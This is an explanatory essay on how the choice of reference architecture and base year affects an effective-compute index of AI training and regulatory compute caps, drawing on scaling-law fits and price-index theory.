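# Choosing the Reference Architecture and Base Year for an Effective-Compute Index of AI Training

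## What effective compute is and where its baseline enters

Effective compute measures the size of an AI training run, adjusted for how good the training methods were. It equals the amount of computation that an older, fixed training method would have needed to produce a model of the same quality. Forecasters use it to combine the growth of computing power and the improvement of methods in one number. It has also come up in debates about regulation, because a legal limit on raw computation permits more capable models each year as methods improve, while a limit on effective compute would stay at roughly the same level of capability. The figure for every training run depends on which older method is chosen as the baseline, and that baseline may later have to be replaced.

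### Compute, loss and better methods

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). *(Training) Compute Thresholds* (Heim, 2024), a guide to using such counts in regulation, distinguishes this total from FLOP/s, which measures a chip's speed. A rule of thumb for language models is C ≈ 6ND, where C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters (adjustable numbers inside the model), and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. By this rule, training a model with one billion parameters on 20 billion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP.

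A language model learns by predicting the next token, and its loss is its average error on text it has not seen. Loss falls in a regular way as models and datasets grow. Formulas that describe this fall are called scaling laws. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, start from a widely used one for the transformer, the standard architecture of current language models:

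L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here E is the loss that would remain however large the model and the dataset became, since text is partly unpredictable. The other two terms shrink as the number of parameters N and the number of tokens D increase, and researchers estimate the constants A, B, α and β by fitting the formula to many training runs. For each compute budget, one division between parameters and data gives the lowest loss, and plotting these lowest losses against compute gives a curve.

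Algorithmic progress moves the curve by letting a run reach a given loss with fewer operations. The gain can come from a new architecture, a better optimiser, a better division of the budget or cleaner data. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, published a newsletter essay that calls "algorithmic progress" probably a misnomer, because most of the improvement may come from data. If so, anyone who holds an old method constant for comparison has to hold its data constant too. The reference recipe is the combination of architecture, data, tuning and scaling rule.

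### From an efficiency gain to a cap

Suppose the reference recipe needs 3.6 × 10^20 FLOP to reach a certain loss, and a newer recipe gets there with 1.2 × 10^20, the budget of the small model above. The compute-equivalent gain, or CEG, is the ratio of the two, which is 3. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by this gain:

1.2 × 10^20 × 3 = 3.6 × 10^20 effective FLOP

The multiplication gives the compute that the reference recipe itself would require. A model's effective compute is therefore the compute at the point on the reference recipe's curve with the same loss. In the simplest picture, which Epoch AI draws and calls oversimplified, a new method shifts the whole curve sideways by one factor, so the factor is the same wherever along the curve it is measured.

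A recalibrated cap runs the calculation in the other direction. The regulator picks a fixed amount of effective compute, K, that corresponds to the capability it does not want developers to exceed. If G(t) is the measured gain of year t's methods over the reference recipe, the permitted training compute is

C(t) = K / G(t)

If K is 10^25 and the gain is 1, developers may use up to 10^25 FLOP. The cap falls to 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP when the gain reaches 4, and to 10^24 FLOP when the gain reaches 10. If the measured gain is twice the true gain, the cap will be half what it should be.

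Heim describes the same adjustment, in which a threshold falls as fast as algorithmic efficiency improves so that it stays tied to one level of capability. He treats that pace as an upper limit, since society may learn to cope with models of a given capability and could then lower the threshold more slowly or not at all. For now, he advises regulators to set thresholds in raw compute rather than effective compute, and to review them regularly. One reason is that developers know their raw compute before training starts, whereas effective compute depends on how well the finished model performs.

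The formula above partly meets that objection. The regulator can measure G on existing models and publish it, so developers only have to count operations. But a developer with an unusually good unpublished method can stay under the FLOP cap and still exceed K. Some of his other objections also remain, including the choice of performance metric and the lack of research on efficiency. He allows, though, that a standardised measure might one day become the "GDP per capita" of AI performance.

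### Recipe, scale and year

"The base" of such an index can refer to the reference recipe, the scale at which recipes are compared, or the year whose value is set to one. In the earliest well-known measurement, *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) used AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, as their reference. They retrained AlexNet and a series of later networks on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images, and counted the training operations each needed to match AlexNet's accuracy of 79.1% when a model gets five guesses per image. EfficientNet, from 2019, needed 44 times fewer operations than AlexNet.

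Some of that factor comes from the training recipe. The AlexNet run made 90 passes through the data, but it had already reached 78.8% accuracy after 62. Hernandez and Brown calculate that if the original designers had stopped there, the gain would have been 30-fold instead of 44-fold. Smoothing the decline of the newer networks' learning rates also often raised their measured efficiency two- to fourfold, with no meaningful effect on final accuracy. "AlexNet" is therefore too loose a definition of a reference recipe for an index meant to carry legal weight. The definition would have to specify the number of passes, the learning-rate schedule, the stopping rule, and how much tuning each newer recipe receives before the comparison.

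The reference scale is the compute budget, or the level of performance, at which the comparison is made. Hernandez and Brown worried that their result depended on it, so they made a second, shallower comparison at 92.9% accuracy, the level of the later network ResNet-50. There EfficientNet had a tenfold advantage over ResNet-50, and efficiency doubled every 17 months, compared with 16 months at the AlexNet level. The agreement surprised them, but it is weaker evidence than it seems because their AlexNet finished at 79.1%, so the reference recipe had to change along with the scale. In language modelling the scale can matter much more. Epoch AI cites an experiment in which the transformer's gain over an older architecture, the LSTM, was 6.3-fold at 10^15 FLOP and 26-fold at 3 × 10^16.

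Changing only the base year rescales the index but keeps the ratios between networks the same. With AlexNet set to 1, the best network of 2018 scores 25 and EfficientNet scores 44. Dividing all three scores by 25 sets 2018 to 1 and gives 0.04, 1 and 1.76. EfficientNet is still 44 times as efficient as AlexNet, and nobody has to retrain anything. Statisticians call this re-referencing. Replacing AlexNet with ResNet-50 as the reference architecture is rebasing, which requires new measurements.

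Ho and colleagues write the year directly into their equations. They define the effective size of a model as

N_eff = N × exp(α′(Y − Y₀))

where Y is the year of the model, Y₀ a reference year and α′ the rate of improvement. A matching equation with its own rate, β′, covers the data. In the reference year the exponent is zero, so effective and actual quantities coincide. Multiplying the two equations together shows that effective compute is actual compute times exp((α′ + β′)(Y − Y₀)). A different Y₀ therefore rescales every figure by the same constant. This convenience rests on an assumption of the model, that methods improve at a steady exponential rate which is the same for small runs and large ones.

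### Units in forecasting since 2020

Hernandez and Brown used their measurement to make an early estimate of effective compute. They asked how much more computation it would have taken to scale up the models of 2012 to match the systems of 2018. The scaling could include more parameters, the extra data these require and some tuning, "but nothing more clever than that". Between those years, the compute of the largest training runs had grown 300,000-fold, and efficiency, measured against AlexNet, had grown 25-fold. Multiplying the two gives an estimated 7.5-million-fold increase in effective compute.

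That product mixes two scales. The factor of 300,000 applies to the largest training runs of 2018, while the factor of 25 applies at the accuracy of a 2012 image classifier. Hernandez and Brown call this part of their work more speculative than the rest, and they think 25 is probably too low for the systems in question. In machine translation, they found a 61-fold gain in three years. They also point out that their method cannot measure the progress that first makes a capability possible, which they suggest might be worth a factor of 100 or more.

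The same difficulty limits how old a base can usefully be. DQN was a 2013 system that learned to play video games. They guess that scaling it up until it matched the 2016 program AlphaGo at Go could have taken 1,000 times as much compute or more. They recommend looking at the whole scaling curve when such a comparison yields an astronomical number without much meaning, and they suggest extrapolating the old recipe's scaling law when a comparison is expensive to run. An index whose base is many years old therefore has to rely on extrapolation, since few people will pay to run an obsolete recipe at the size of a current one.

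Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, used a different unit. The report, written for the funder Open Philanthropy, estimates how much computation it would take to train a "transformative" AI model, one that would raise world economic growth severalfold. Cotra derives a probability distribution over FLOP from biological quantities, such as the computation a human brain performs from birth to adulthood or that of all animal brains over the course of evolution. The hypotheses she weights most heavily have medians between about 10^31 and 10^38 FLOP. All these estimates are conditional on "2020 architectures and algorithms". Cotra repeats this condition in the report's last paragraph and adds that the distributions for later years will put more weight on low amounts of computation, because algorithms will have improved.

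No one could measure a gain against this base as they can against AlexNet. By Cotra's account, the most compute-intensive training run of 2019 was for the game-playing system AlphaStar. It took about 10^23 FLOP, some eight orders of magnitude less than the lowest of those medians. The "2020 algorithms" are also not a program that someone could rerun, because she counts as available optimisation techniques that researchers could design within a few years of effort.

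Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, builds on Cotra's estimates to ask how quickly AI might go from being able to automate 20% of cognitive tasks to being able to automate all of them. He defines effective compute as "software * physical compute", so one FLOP with 2025 software, for example, may be worth ten with 2020 software. In his best-guess scenario, AI can perform 20% of tasks at 10^32 effective FLOP and all of them at 10^36. A footnote defines 10^36 effective FLOP as the equivalent of 10^36 FLOP with 2020 algorithms.

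The written report therefore keeps Cotra's base year. It also states explicitly what that year includes, giving the experts of 2020 some two to five years to experiment with the enormous new quantity of compute before they design the training run. Hernandez and Brown had considered a similar baseline for 2012, based on what an elite team with a large budget could achieve, but dropped it because nobody could observe it. The loose definition does little harm in a forecast, but a regulator could not use it to calculate G.

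Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* introduces a website where readers can run Davidson's model, which Epoch AI coded. The unit there is "2022 FLOP" instead of 2020 FLOP, but the median requirement is still about 10^36. Davidson assumes that software for this purpose doubles in quality every 2.5 years, so 10^36 FLOP with 2022 methods are worth about 1.7 times as many FLOP with 2020 methods. That difference is negligible next to an uncertainty of many orders of magnitude, but in a compute cap, the same change of base year would raise the permitted compute by 70%. Davidson's forecast of speed depends mostly on the ratio between 10^32 and 10^36, which is the same in either unit.

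### The same number on different bases

Efficiency may be improving much faster than that. Published estimates vary widely, but if we assume a round figure of a threefold gain every year, the gains between 2017 and 2023 multiply to 3^6, or 729. On that assumption, 10^24 FLOP with 2023 methods is equivalent to 7.29 × 10^26 FLOP with 2017 methods. The table gives this conversion for three base years and shows the effect on a rule that allows "10^24 units" without adjusting for the base year.

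| Base year | Effective compute of a 10^24 FLOP run with 2023 methods | Training compute that "10^24 units" allows in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10^24 | 10^24 FLOP |
| 2020 | 2.7 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^22 FLOP |
| 2017 | 7.29 × 10^26 | 1.4 × 10^21 FLOP |

A legislator who copied a cap of 10^24 units from a document with a 2023 base into one with a 2017 base would tighten the rule by a factor of 729. Converting K along with G avoids this. A cap of 7.29 × 10^26 units on the 2017 base allows 10^24 FLOP in 2023 and a third of that in 2024, as does a cap of 10^24 units on the 2023 base.

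The conversion is only as accurate as the estimate of the gain, and errors in the yearly rate compound. If efficiency had in fact grown 2.5-fold a year, the factor for six years would be 244. A legal cap of 7.29 × 10^26 units of 2017 compute would then allow 3 × 10^24 FLOP in 2023, three times what the regulator intended, once the gain was measured correctly. The conversion also assumes the same factor for runs of every size. Where the gain grows with scale, as in the comparison of the transformer with the LSTM, a factor measured on small runs gives the wrong K for large ones.

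## Index theory: when a change of base matters

Replacing the reference recipe leaves the cap unchanged in every year if each improvement in training saves the same proportion of compute in small runs and large ones. If the saving grows with the size of the run, the choice of base can change the cap by orders of magnitude. A regulator can avoid this by measuring the saving at exactly the loss the cap enforces, because the reference recipe then drops out of the calculation.

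### Constant gains and the circularity test

Suppose an old recipe R needs 9 times as much compute as a middle recipe S to reach any given loss, and S needs 5 times as much as a new recipe N. R then needs 9 × 5 = 45 times as much as N. If G_RN stands for the compute-equivalent gain of N over R, and the other gains follow the same pattern,

G_RN = G_RS × G_SN

Now let a regulator use R as the reference and set a cap of K = 4.5 × 10^25 effective FLOP. Developers with recipe N may spend K/45, or 10^24 FLOP. When the regulator replaces R with S, it has to convert K as well, by dividing it by G_RS. The new K is 5 × 10^24, N's gain over S is 5, and developers may still spend 10^24 FLOP. In symbols,

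(K / G_RS) / G_SN = K / G_RN

Any later recipe can replace N in this equation, so the cap follows the same path on either base, and rebasing has no more effect than re-referencing.

The proof applies to complete recipes. Gains from single components multiply less reliably. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) measured the gains from a modern transformer's components separately. The product of these gains, including the step from the LSTM, was 21.7, but comparing the complete modern recipe directly with the LSTM at the same loss gave 7.9.

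Some improvements seem to give a roughly constant gain. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* gives the example of layer normalisation, which sped up the small networks of 2016 and is still common in current models. Its counterexample is multi-query attention, a memory-saving technique that helps little in small models and much more in large ones. The distinction affects how much testing an index needs. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, points out that a single test at one scale would be enough to measure a constant gain, if we somehow knew beforehand that it was constant.

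Statisticians studied the same property in price indices in the nineteenth century. A price index P(0, 1) compares the general level of prices in period 1 with the level in period 0. It passes the circularity test if

P(0, 2) = P(0, 1) × P(1, 2)

so that a direct comparison of periods 0 and 2 gives the same answer as a chain through period 1. Diewert (2021), in *The Axiomatic or Test Approach to Index Number Theory*, a chapter drafted for the IMF's *Consumer Price Index Manual* (2025), traces the idea to Westergaard in 1890 and the name to the economist Irving Fisher in 1922. A weaker requirement is the time reversal test, under which a move from one period to another and back has to return the index to its starting value.

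Diewert proves that, under mild conditions, the only index of the usual kind that passes the circularity test is a weighted geometric average of the individual price changes, with fixed weights. The conditions include that the index rises when a current price rises and does not depend on the units of measurement. The statistical tutorial *Rebasing* shows that dividing the whole series of such an index by its value in period k moves the base from period 0 to period k, and gives the same result as calculating the index from period k. An effective-compute index can be rebased the same way if compute gains are constant.

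Fisher had already guessed that only constant weights would pass the circularity test, but he did not think they were correct. In a passage that Diewert quotes, Fisher argues that comparing 1913 with 1914 requires one set of weights and comparing 1913 with 1915 requires another. His objection also applies to training recipes. If a new architecture saves more in a run of 10^22 FLOP than in one of 10^18, any single figure for its gain is wrong for at least one of those runs.

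### Gains that grow with the run

To see how much this can matter, let each recipe follow a power law. Take the loss, subtract the part that no model can remove (the E of the scaling formula), and call the remainder the reducible loss. If developers divide each budget well between parameters and data, then

reducible loss = A · C^(−a)

On logarithmic axes this is a straight line. The exponent a sets its slope and the coefficient A its height. A run with the new recipe N matches a run with the reference recipe R when

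A_R · C_R^(−a_R) = A_N · C_N^(−a_N)

Solving for the compute that the reference recipe needs gives

C_R = (A_R/A_N)^(1/a_R) · C_N^(a_N/a_R)

which is the effective compute of a run that spends C_N FLOP with the new recipe. Dividing by C_N gives the gain:

G = (A_R/A_N)^(1/a_R) · C_N^(a_N/a_R − 1)

If the two exponents are equal, the power of C_N is zero and the gain is constant, as in the simplest case in the previous section. If the new recipe has the larger exponent, the gain grows with compute. The gain can also shrink as compute grows. Forethought cites a paper which claims that filtering training data helps at small amounts of compute and does harm at large enough ones.

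Gundlach and colleagues fitted these lines to small training runs. For an LSTM they found A = 39.7 and a = 0.067, and for a modern transformer A = 86.2 and a = 0.093. The transformer's larger A does not make it worse in practice, since the two lines cross near 10^13 FLOP and the fits use runs from 10^16 FLOP upwards. With the LSTM as the reference, the formulas become

C_R = 9.4 × 10^−6 · C_N^1.388 and G = 9.4 × 10^−6 · C_N^0.388

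so the gain rises about 2.4-fold whenever the transformer's budget rises tenfold.

Gundlach and colleagues use 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP as the compute budget for 2023. If a transformer has this budget, an LSTM needs 4.7 × 10^25 FLOP to match it, and the gain is about 3,600. But one could equally give the 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP to the LSTM. A transformer then needs only 3.6 × 10^19 FLOP to match it, and the gain is about 365. Both calculations are correct and use the same two curves. They differ because they compare the recipes at different levels of performance. An LSTM with this budget reaches a loss of about 3.21, and a transformer reaches 2.66. (Both figures include an irreducible loss of 1.9.)

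The larger gain is exactly the smaller one raised to the power a_N/a_R. Here, 365^1.388 is about 3,600. If the lines were parallel, the power would be 1 and the two gains would be equal. For any pair of recipes with different slopes, the two gains differ more as they get larger.

The statement "the transformer is 3,600 times as efficient as the LSTM" is therefore incomplete without a compute budget and the recipe to which that budget belongs. Gundlach and colleagues make this precise by distinguishing a CEG function from a CEG multiplier. The function f is defined so that, for every budget C of the old recipe, the new recipe achieves the same performance with C/f(C). A multiplier is the value of f at one chosen budget. Most published efficiency gains are multipliers.

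CEG functions still combine without error along a chain of recipes, provided that each step starts at the budget where the previous step ended:

f_RN(C) = f_RS(C) × f_SN(C / f_RS(C))

Multipliers measured at a common budget generally cannot be multiplied across successive steps to give the direct comparison. Gundlach and colleagues also fitted a transformer with several components put back to their early form (A = 74.9, a = 0.089), which can serve as a middle step. With 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP for the older recipe in each comparison, the fits give a gain of 234 from the LSTM to the early transformer and 1.97 from the early transformer to the modern one. The product is 461, but the direct comparison gives 365. The second step should have started from 5.6 × 10^19 FLOP, the budget at which the early transformer matches the LSTM trained with 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP. The gain there is 1.56, and 234 × 1.56 is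 365. Using the same budget for both steps therefore produces a 26% error, even though the exponents of the two transformers differ only slightly (0.089 and 0.093).

These large gains are all imprecise. The smaller figure comes from extending the LSTM's line about five orders of magnitude beyond its largest runs, which ended near 10^17 FLOP, and the larger one comes from extending it by more than eight. The LSTM's fitted exponent has a margin of error of 0.001. Changing the exponent by that much, with the line held in place at 10^17 FLOP, changes the gain of 3,600 to roughly 2,700 or 4,900. Gundlach and colleagues tested a larger change, of 25% in the difference between the two exponents, on their estimate of 3,360-fold total progress between 2012 and 2023. With the line held in place at 10^16 FLOP, their estimate ranged from 485 to 35,860. The 3,360 figure is close to 3,600 only by coincidence,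 because it also includes other improvements and a less efficient scaling rule for early transformers.

A gain can also depend on scale without a lasting difference in slope between two power laws. Under an influential scaling rule from 2020, developers were to put most of any extra compute into more parameters. Under the "Chinchilla" rule of 2022, they were to increase parameters and data equally. Gundlach and colleagues derived a formula for the gain from switching to the newer rule as a function of compute. It gives 2.6 at 10^16 FLOP, 1.1 at 10^18, 1.2 at 10^20 and 3.7 at 1.3 × 10^22. A regulator that tested the two rules at 10^18 FLOP would have concluded that the switch hardly mattered. This is one reason the definition of a reference recipe has to include its scaling rule.

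### Base weights and current weights

Price statisticians know this kind of disagreement well. A Laspeyres index measures how the cost of the base period's purchases has changed, and a Paasche index does the same for the current period's purchases. The Australian Bureau of Statistics guide *Re-referencing and linking price indexes* gives an example with three kinds of socks. The base period's purchases cost $530 at the time and $690 two periods later, so the Laspeyres index is 130.2. By then shoppers have moved away from the boys' socks, whose price rose most. Their new purchases cost $548 and would have cost $432 at base-period prices, so the Paasche index is 126.9.

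The gain of 365 resembles the Laspeyres figure, since it is calculated by fixing the old recipe's budget and finding what the new recipe would need. The gain of 3,600 resembles the Paasche figure, since it starts from the new recipe's budget. The two gains differ almost tenfold, compared with 2.6% for the two answers in the sock example, because a small gap between exponents has a large effect on a budget with 23 digits.

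Both pairs fail the time reversal test because their forward and backward changes do not multiply to 1. If sock prices and purchases return to their starting values, the Laspeyres index for the return is 78.8, and 1.302 × 0.788 is 1.026. For the recipes, moving from the LSTM to the transformer at a base budget of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP gives a factor of 365. Moving back, with the transformer as the base and the same budget, gives 1/3,600, so the product is 0.10.

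In price statistics the errors are often small enough to ignore. Dividing the Laspeyres sock index by its value in period 1 gives a price rise of 14.0% between periods 1 and 2, while an index with proper period 1 weights gives 12.9%. According to *Rebasing*, statisticians usually overlook this "theoretical wrinkle" and divide anyway. Another remedy is the Fisher index, the geometric mean of Laspeyres and Paasche, which passes the time reversal test. The corresponding average of 365 and 3,600 is about 1,145, but it would be of little use in a cap. If the regulator had set K at 4.7 × 10^25 LSTM-equivalent FLOP to stop transformers at a loss of 2.66, dividing by 1,145 would permit 4.1 × 10^22 FLOP, about three times the correct amount.

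### A cap at a fixed loss

Fisher's objection is a good one against a general measure of progress, because such a measure has no natural scale at which to compare recipes. For a recalibrated cap, the natural scale is the performance that the cap is meant to prevent developers from exceeding.

Call that loss L*, and let C_R(L*) be the compute with which recipe R reaches it. Assume that each recipe's loss falls steadily with compute and eventually reaches L*, so that this number exists and is unique. On the base of recipe R, the regulator sets K = C_R(L*). The gain of the current recipe N, measured at L*, is

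G = C_R(L*) / C_N(L*)

The cap is therefore

K / G = C_R(L*) / [C_R(L*) / C_N(L*)] = C_N(L*)

The reference recipe has cancelled. What remains is the compute with which current methods reach L*, whatever recipe the regulator started from. The proof does not need power laws or constant gains. The fitted curves illustrate it for a cap at a loss of 2.66:

| Reference recipe | K, in effective FLOP | Gain of the modern transformer at a loss of 2.66 | Permitted training compute |
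|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 4.7 × 10^25 | 3,600 | 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP |
| Early transformer | 2.6 × 10^22 | 2.0 | 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP |
| Modern transformer | 1.3 × 10^22 | 1 | 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP |

In index theory, the Lowe index is a close counterpart to an effective-compute index with a fixed loss. It prices the same basket of goods in every period, and the basket need not come from either of the periods being compared. The fixed loss corresponds to this fixed basket. Diewert shows that the Lowe index passes a version of the circularity test, because each comparison is the ratio of the same basket's cost in two periods. He criticizes the index because buyers change their habits, so an old basket misstates inflation for people who no longer buy it. That matters less for a cap, as long as the regulator still wants to stop developers at the same loss.

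A regulator with a fixed loss target therefore does not need a reference recipe. It could estimate the compute at which the best current recipe reaches L* and publish that number. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, proposes perplexity in *Perplexity and Intelligence* as a measure for comparing developers and informing shared safety standards. As *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) summarises the proposal, laboratories would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, notes that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to solve problems and write code. Cancellation keeps the loss constant, but a model at that loss can therefore still become more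 useful or dangerous.

Errors in the reference curve also cancel, but only if K and G come from the same estimate of it. Suppose a statute fixes K at 4.7 × 10^25 and new experiments then change the estimated slope of the LSTM's line, raising the gain from 3,600 to 4,900. The cap falls by about a quarter, to 9.6 × 10^21 FLOP, although transformers have not improved. To prevent this, the regulator would have to revise K whenever it revised the curve, which is easier if the law specifies L* and leaves K to be calculated.

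### Where the cancellation fails

The most likely mistake is to measure the gain at another scale, because small experiments take little compute. When Gundlach and colleagues compared the transformer with the LSTM at a loss of 5.3, the gain was 7.9. (The rounded constants above would give 6.8.) If a regulator divided its K of 4.7 × 10^25 by 7.9, it would permit 5.9 × 10^24 FLOP, about 450 times too much. At a loss of 4.4 the measured gain was 29, and the resulting cap would still be more than 120 times too high. The early transformer is a much safer reference. The modern transformer's gain over it was 1.33 at a loss of 5.3, compared with about 2.0 at the cap, so the same mistake would make the cap only about 50% too high. Choosing a reference recipe whose slope is close to that of current recipes therefore reduces the error from measuring at the wrong scale.

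The scale can also shift without anyone deciding to change it. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, uses invented numbers to show how a company might calculate a year's progress. The company trains its best model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. The 2025 methods would need 10^26 FLOP to match the new model, so the gain is about 3.3. If the company instead tries the 2026 methods at the 2025 budget, the old methods might need 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to match the result, and the gain is 2.5. Davidson argues that companies probably measure progress every few months, so compute grows little between comparisons and the bias in each is small. But small biases compound in an index that links the comparisons. If these numbers recurred every year, the two series would differ by a factor of 18 after ten years, and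 neither would measure the gain at the loss set by the cap.

Extrapolating a growth rate also makes the result depend on the reference recipe. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of transformers that all use mixture of experts, a method in which only part of the model is active for each token. Only their compute grows from year to year. The gain grows by about 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, but stays at 2 when measured against an ordinary transformer without mixture of experts. A regulator that cut its cap in line with the LSTM figure would reduce it by a factor of 11.5 in five years, even though the method had not changed.

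The zero in this example depends on the mixture of experts giving the same gain at every scale. Forethought cites later papers in which the gain grows with compute, with one estimate of 7 at 10^22 FLOP and another of 20 at 10^20 FLOP. This weakens the example, but the argument still holds because a different reference would still give a different rate. In projections by Gundlach and colleagues, which Forethought also reports, efficiency relative to the oldest recipe rose 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025 if runs grew as they actually did, but only 155-fold at a constant 10^18 FLOP. A cap that keeps the loss fixed lets runs shrink as methods improve, so a rate from a period when runs were growing rapidly is a poor guide to how fast the cap should fall.

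Growth rates can also change abruptly. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analysed the losses of 13 OpenAI models on one fixed set of the company's own code. The logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. These figures reflect both larger runs and better methods, so they do not measure G. Still, a schedule based on the trend up to 2025 could have badly misjudged the following year.

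Changing the test set breaks the cancellation because a loss value is meaningful only for the text on which it was measured. Gundlach and colleagues list estimates of the irreducible loss between 1.68 and 2.01 for various collections of web text. They also warn that perplexity depends on the tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens. Suppose the regulator calculated K on text with an irreducible loss of 1.9 and later moves to text where it is 1.69, while the reducible loss follows the same curves as before. A total loss of 2.66 is now easier to reach. If the regulator keeps the old K but measures the gain at 2.66 on the new text, the cap is 3.6 × 10^22 FLOP with an LSTM base and 1.5 × 10^22 with an early-transformer base. To restore the cancellation, the regulator would have to translate L* to the new text and recalculate K.

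Progress in training data makes a single fixed test harder to defend. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained models on combinations of recipes and datasets from 2019 to 2025. They compared the models on ten mostly multiple-choice benchmarks rather than by loss on one fixed text, because the training data differed. At 10^19 FLOP they found a 12-fold gain from better data and a 3.7-fold gain from better models. A regulator that wants to count the data gains may therefore have to replace loss with benchmark scores. The proof works for any fixed measure of performance, as long as K, the gain and the target all use the same one.

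Finally, the reference recipe may never reach the target. Gundlach and colleagues note that the CEG function can be undefined if one recipe's performance levels off, since no amount of compute would then suffice. K and the gain would both be infinite, even though C_N(L*), the compute that current methods need, is finite. Hernandez and Brown ran into this limit with AlexNet, which they had to replace for their harder comparison. The calculation above assumes that the LSTM could reach a loss of 2.66 with 4.7 × 10^25 FLOP, but nobody has trained this LSTM with more than a tiny fraction of that compute, and its loss may level off long before that point.

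## Controlled experiments: how the reference recipe changes measured efficiency

In controlled experiments, the reference recipe affects both how large a measured efficiency gain is and how fast it seems to grow. A badly tuned reference can inflate the gain twofold or more. These experiments train old and new recipes side by side, mostly with far less compute than current models use.

### The LSTM and two transformers

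Gundlach and colleagues, whose fitted curves supplied the examples in the previous section, trained three recipes on the same web text. The oldest is an LSTM, a network that reads one token at a time and carries a running summary forward. Most of its settings come from a 2017 study of well-tuned LSTMs. The newest is a "modern" transformer with components that are now standard. The "retro" transformer is the modern one with early versions of four parts: the activation function inside each layer, the normalisation that keeps signals at a stable size, the encoding of word order, and the schedule for lowering the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the model. Everything else stays the same, including the tokenizer from GPT-2, a 2019 model, so the retro transformer only approximates a 2017 recipe.

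The transformers had between 1.6 and 29 million parameters and the LSTMs between 1.6 and 20.5 million. At 40 tokens per parameter, the rule C ≈ 6ND gives about 2 × 10^17 FLOP for the largest transformer run and about half that for the largest LSTM run. The final experiments took three days on eight V100 GPUs. For each architecture, Gundlach and colleagues tried eight learning rates at each of eleven model widths, fitted a curve to the best rates, and used it to set the rates for the full runs. The trial runs used only 5% of the recommended amount of text, so the chosen rates may not be the best for full runs.

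At these sizes, the vocabulary takes up much of the model, because the model stores a list of numbers for each of 50,257 tokens. In the largest LSTM each list has 384 entries, so the vocabulary accounts for 19.3 million of the 20.5 million parameters. In the largest transformer it accounts for 12.9 million of 29 million. The recurrent part, which makes the network an LSTM, is about 6% of the largest one. In a very large LSTM of the same design, the recurrent part would hold most of the parameters, and none of the runs tested how the loss falls in that case. This is a reason to distrust the extrapolated LSTM curve even where it fits the small runs closely.

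These runs produced the previously given gains of 7.9 and 29 over the LSTM. Epoch AI's figures of 6.3 and 26 come from the paper's first version. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) had already estimated a gain of 20 to 50 from the transformer, using somewhat larger models of about 50 and 110 million parameters. The two studies used different set-ups, but both found that the transformer's advantage depends on compute.

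Neither result holds for recurrent networks in general. The LSTM in these experiments learned from error signals that reached back only 32 tokens, while the transformer could look at all 128 tokens in its context, and a longer reach might have narrowed the gap. Gundlach and colleagues also left out designs introduced after 2018. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025) compares transformers with a modern descendant of the LSTM. The best models of both kinds fell close to a single line relating loss to model size. But the xLSTM needs less computation for a model of a given size, so the same compute budget can train a larger model, and it outperformed the transformer. With the xLSTM as the reference, the transformer's gain would be below 1. Even the older LSTM can outperform a transformer on some tasks, according to *GATE* (2025), which presents an economic model of AI automation and lists this among the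 limits of effective compute.

Gundlach and colleagues lowered their extrapolated total for 2012 to 2023 from 6,930-fold in the first version of their paper to 3,360-fold in the current one. (Forethought's figure of 21,400-fold for 2017 to 2025 also comes from the first version.) The range given earlier for the current total, 485 to 35,860, spans a factor of 74 even though it assumes that the LSTM's line stays fixed at 10^16 FLOP. Changing the exponent without adjusting the coefficient A gives a range of 17 to 2.16 million. This wider range overstates the uncertainty, because changing the exponent alone also changes the predicted losses at sizes where Gundlach and colleagues trained models.

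Their qualitative conclusion is more robust, since most of the measured progress in all of these variants comes from the move to the transformer and the later change of scaling rule. The choice of optimiser (the algorithm that updates the parameters) had little effect on the slope of the transformer's curve.

### Separate gains and combined gains

To find out what each component contributed, Gundlach and colleagues started from a modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters and reverted one component at a time. They measured how much more compute each altered model needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

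| Change | Gain in compute efficiency |
|---|---|
| Normalising before each block instead of after it | 1.87 |
| AdamW instead of plain gradient descent as the optimiser | 1.67 |
| Rotary instead of sinusoidal encoding of word order | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU instead of GeLU as the activation function | 1.17 |
| A different learning-rate schedule | less than 1.05 |

Even these modest numbers depend on the experimental set-up. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* reports 1.7 for rotary encoding, while Gundlach and colleagues cite another study that found between 1.1 and 1.3. They expect the benefit to depend on how much text the model processes at once.

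Multiplying the components' separate gains also overstates their combined effect. For the four parts that distinguish the modern transformer from the retro one, the product is 3.55, but comparing the two models directly gives 1.33. This discrepancy accounts for most of the gap between 21.7 and 7.9 in the comparison with the LSTM. Gundlach and colleagues compare the problem to testing a Model T engine in a modern car. The engine would probably perform worse there than in the original car because the other parts do not suit it, so the test would overestimate progress in engines.

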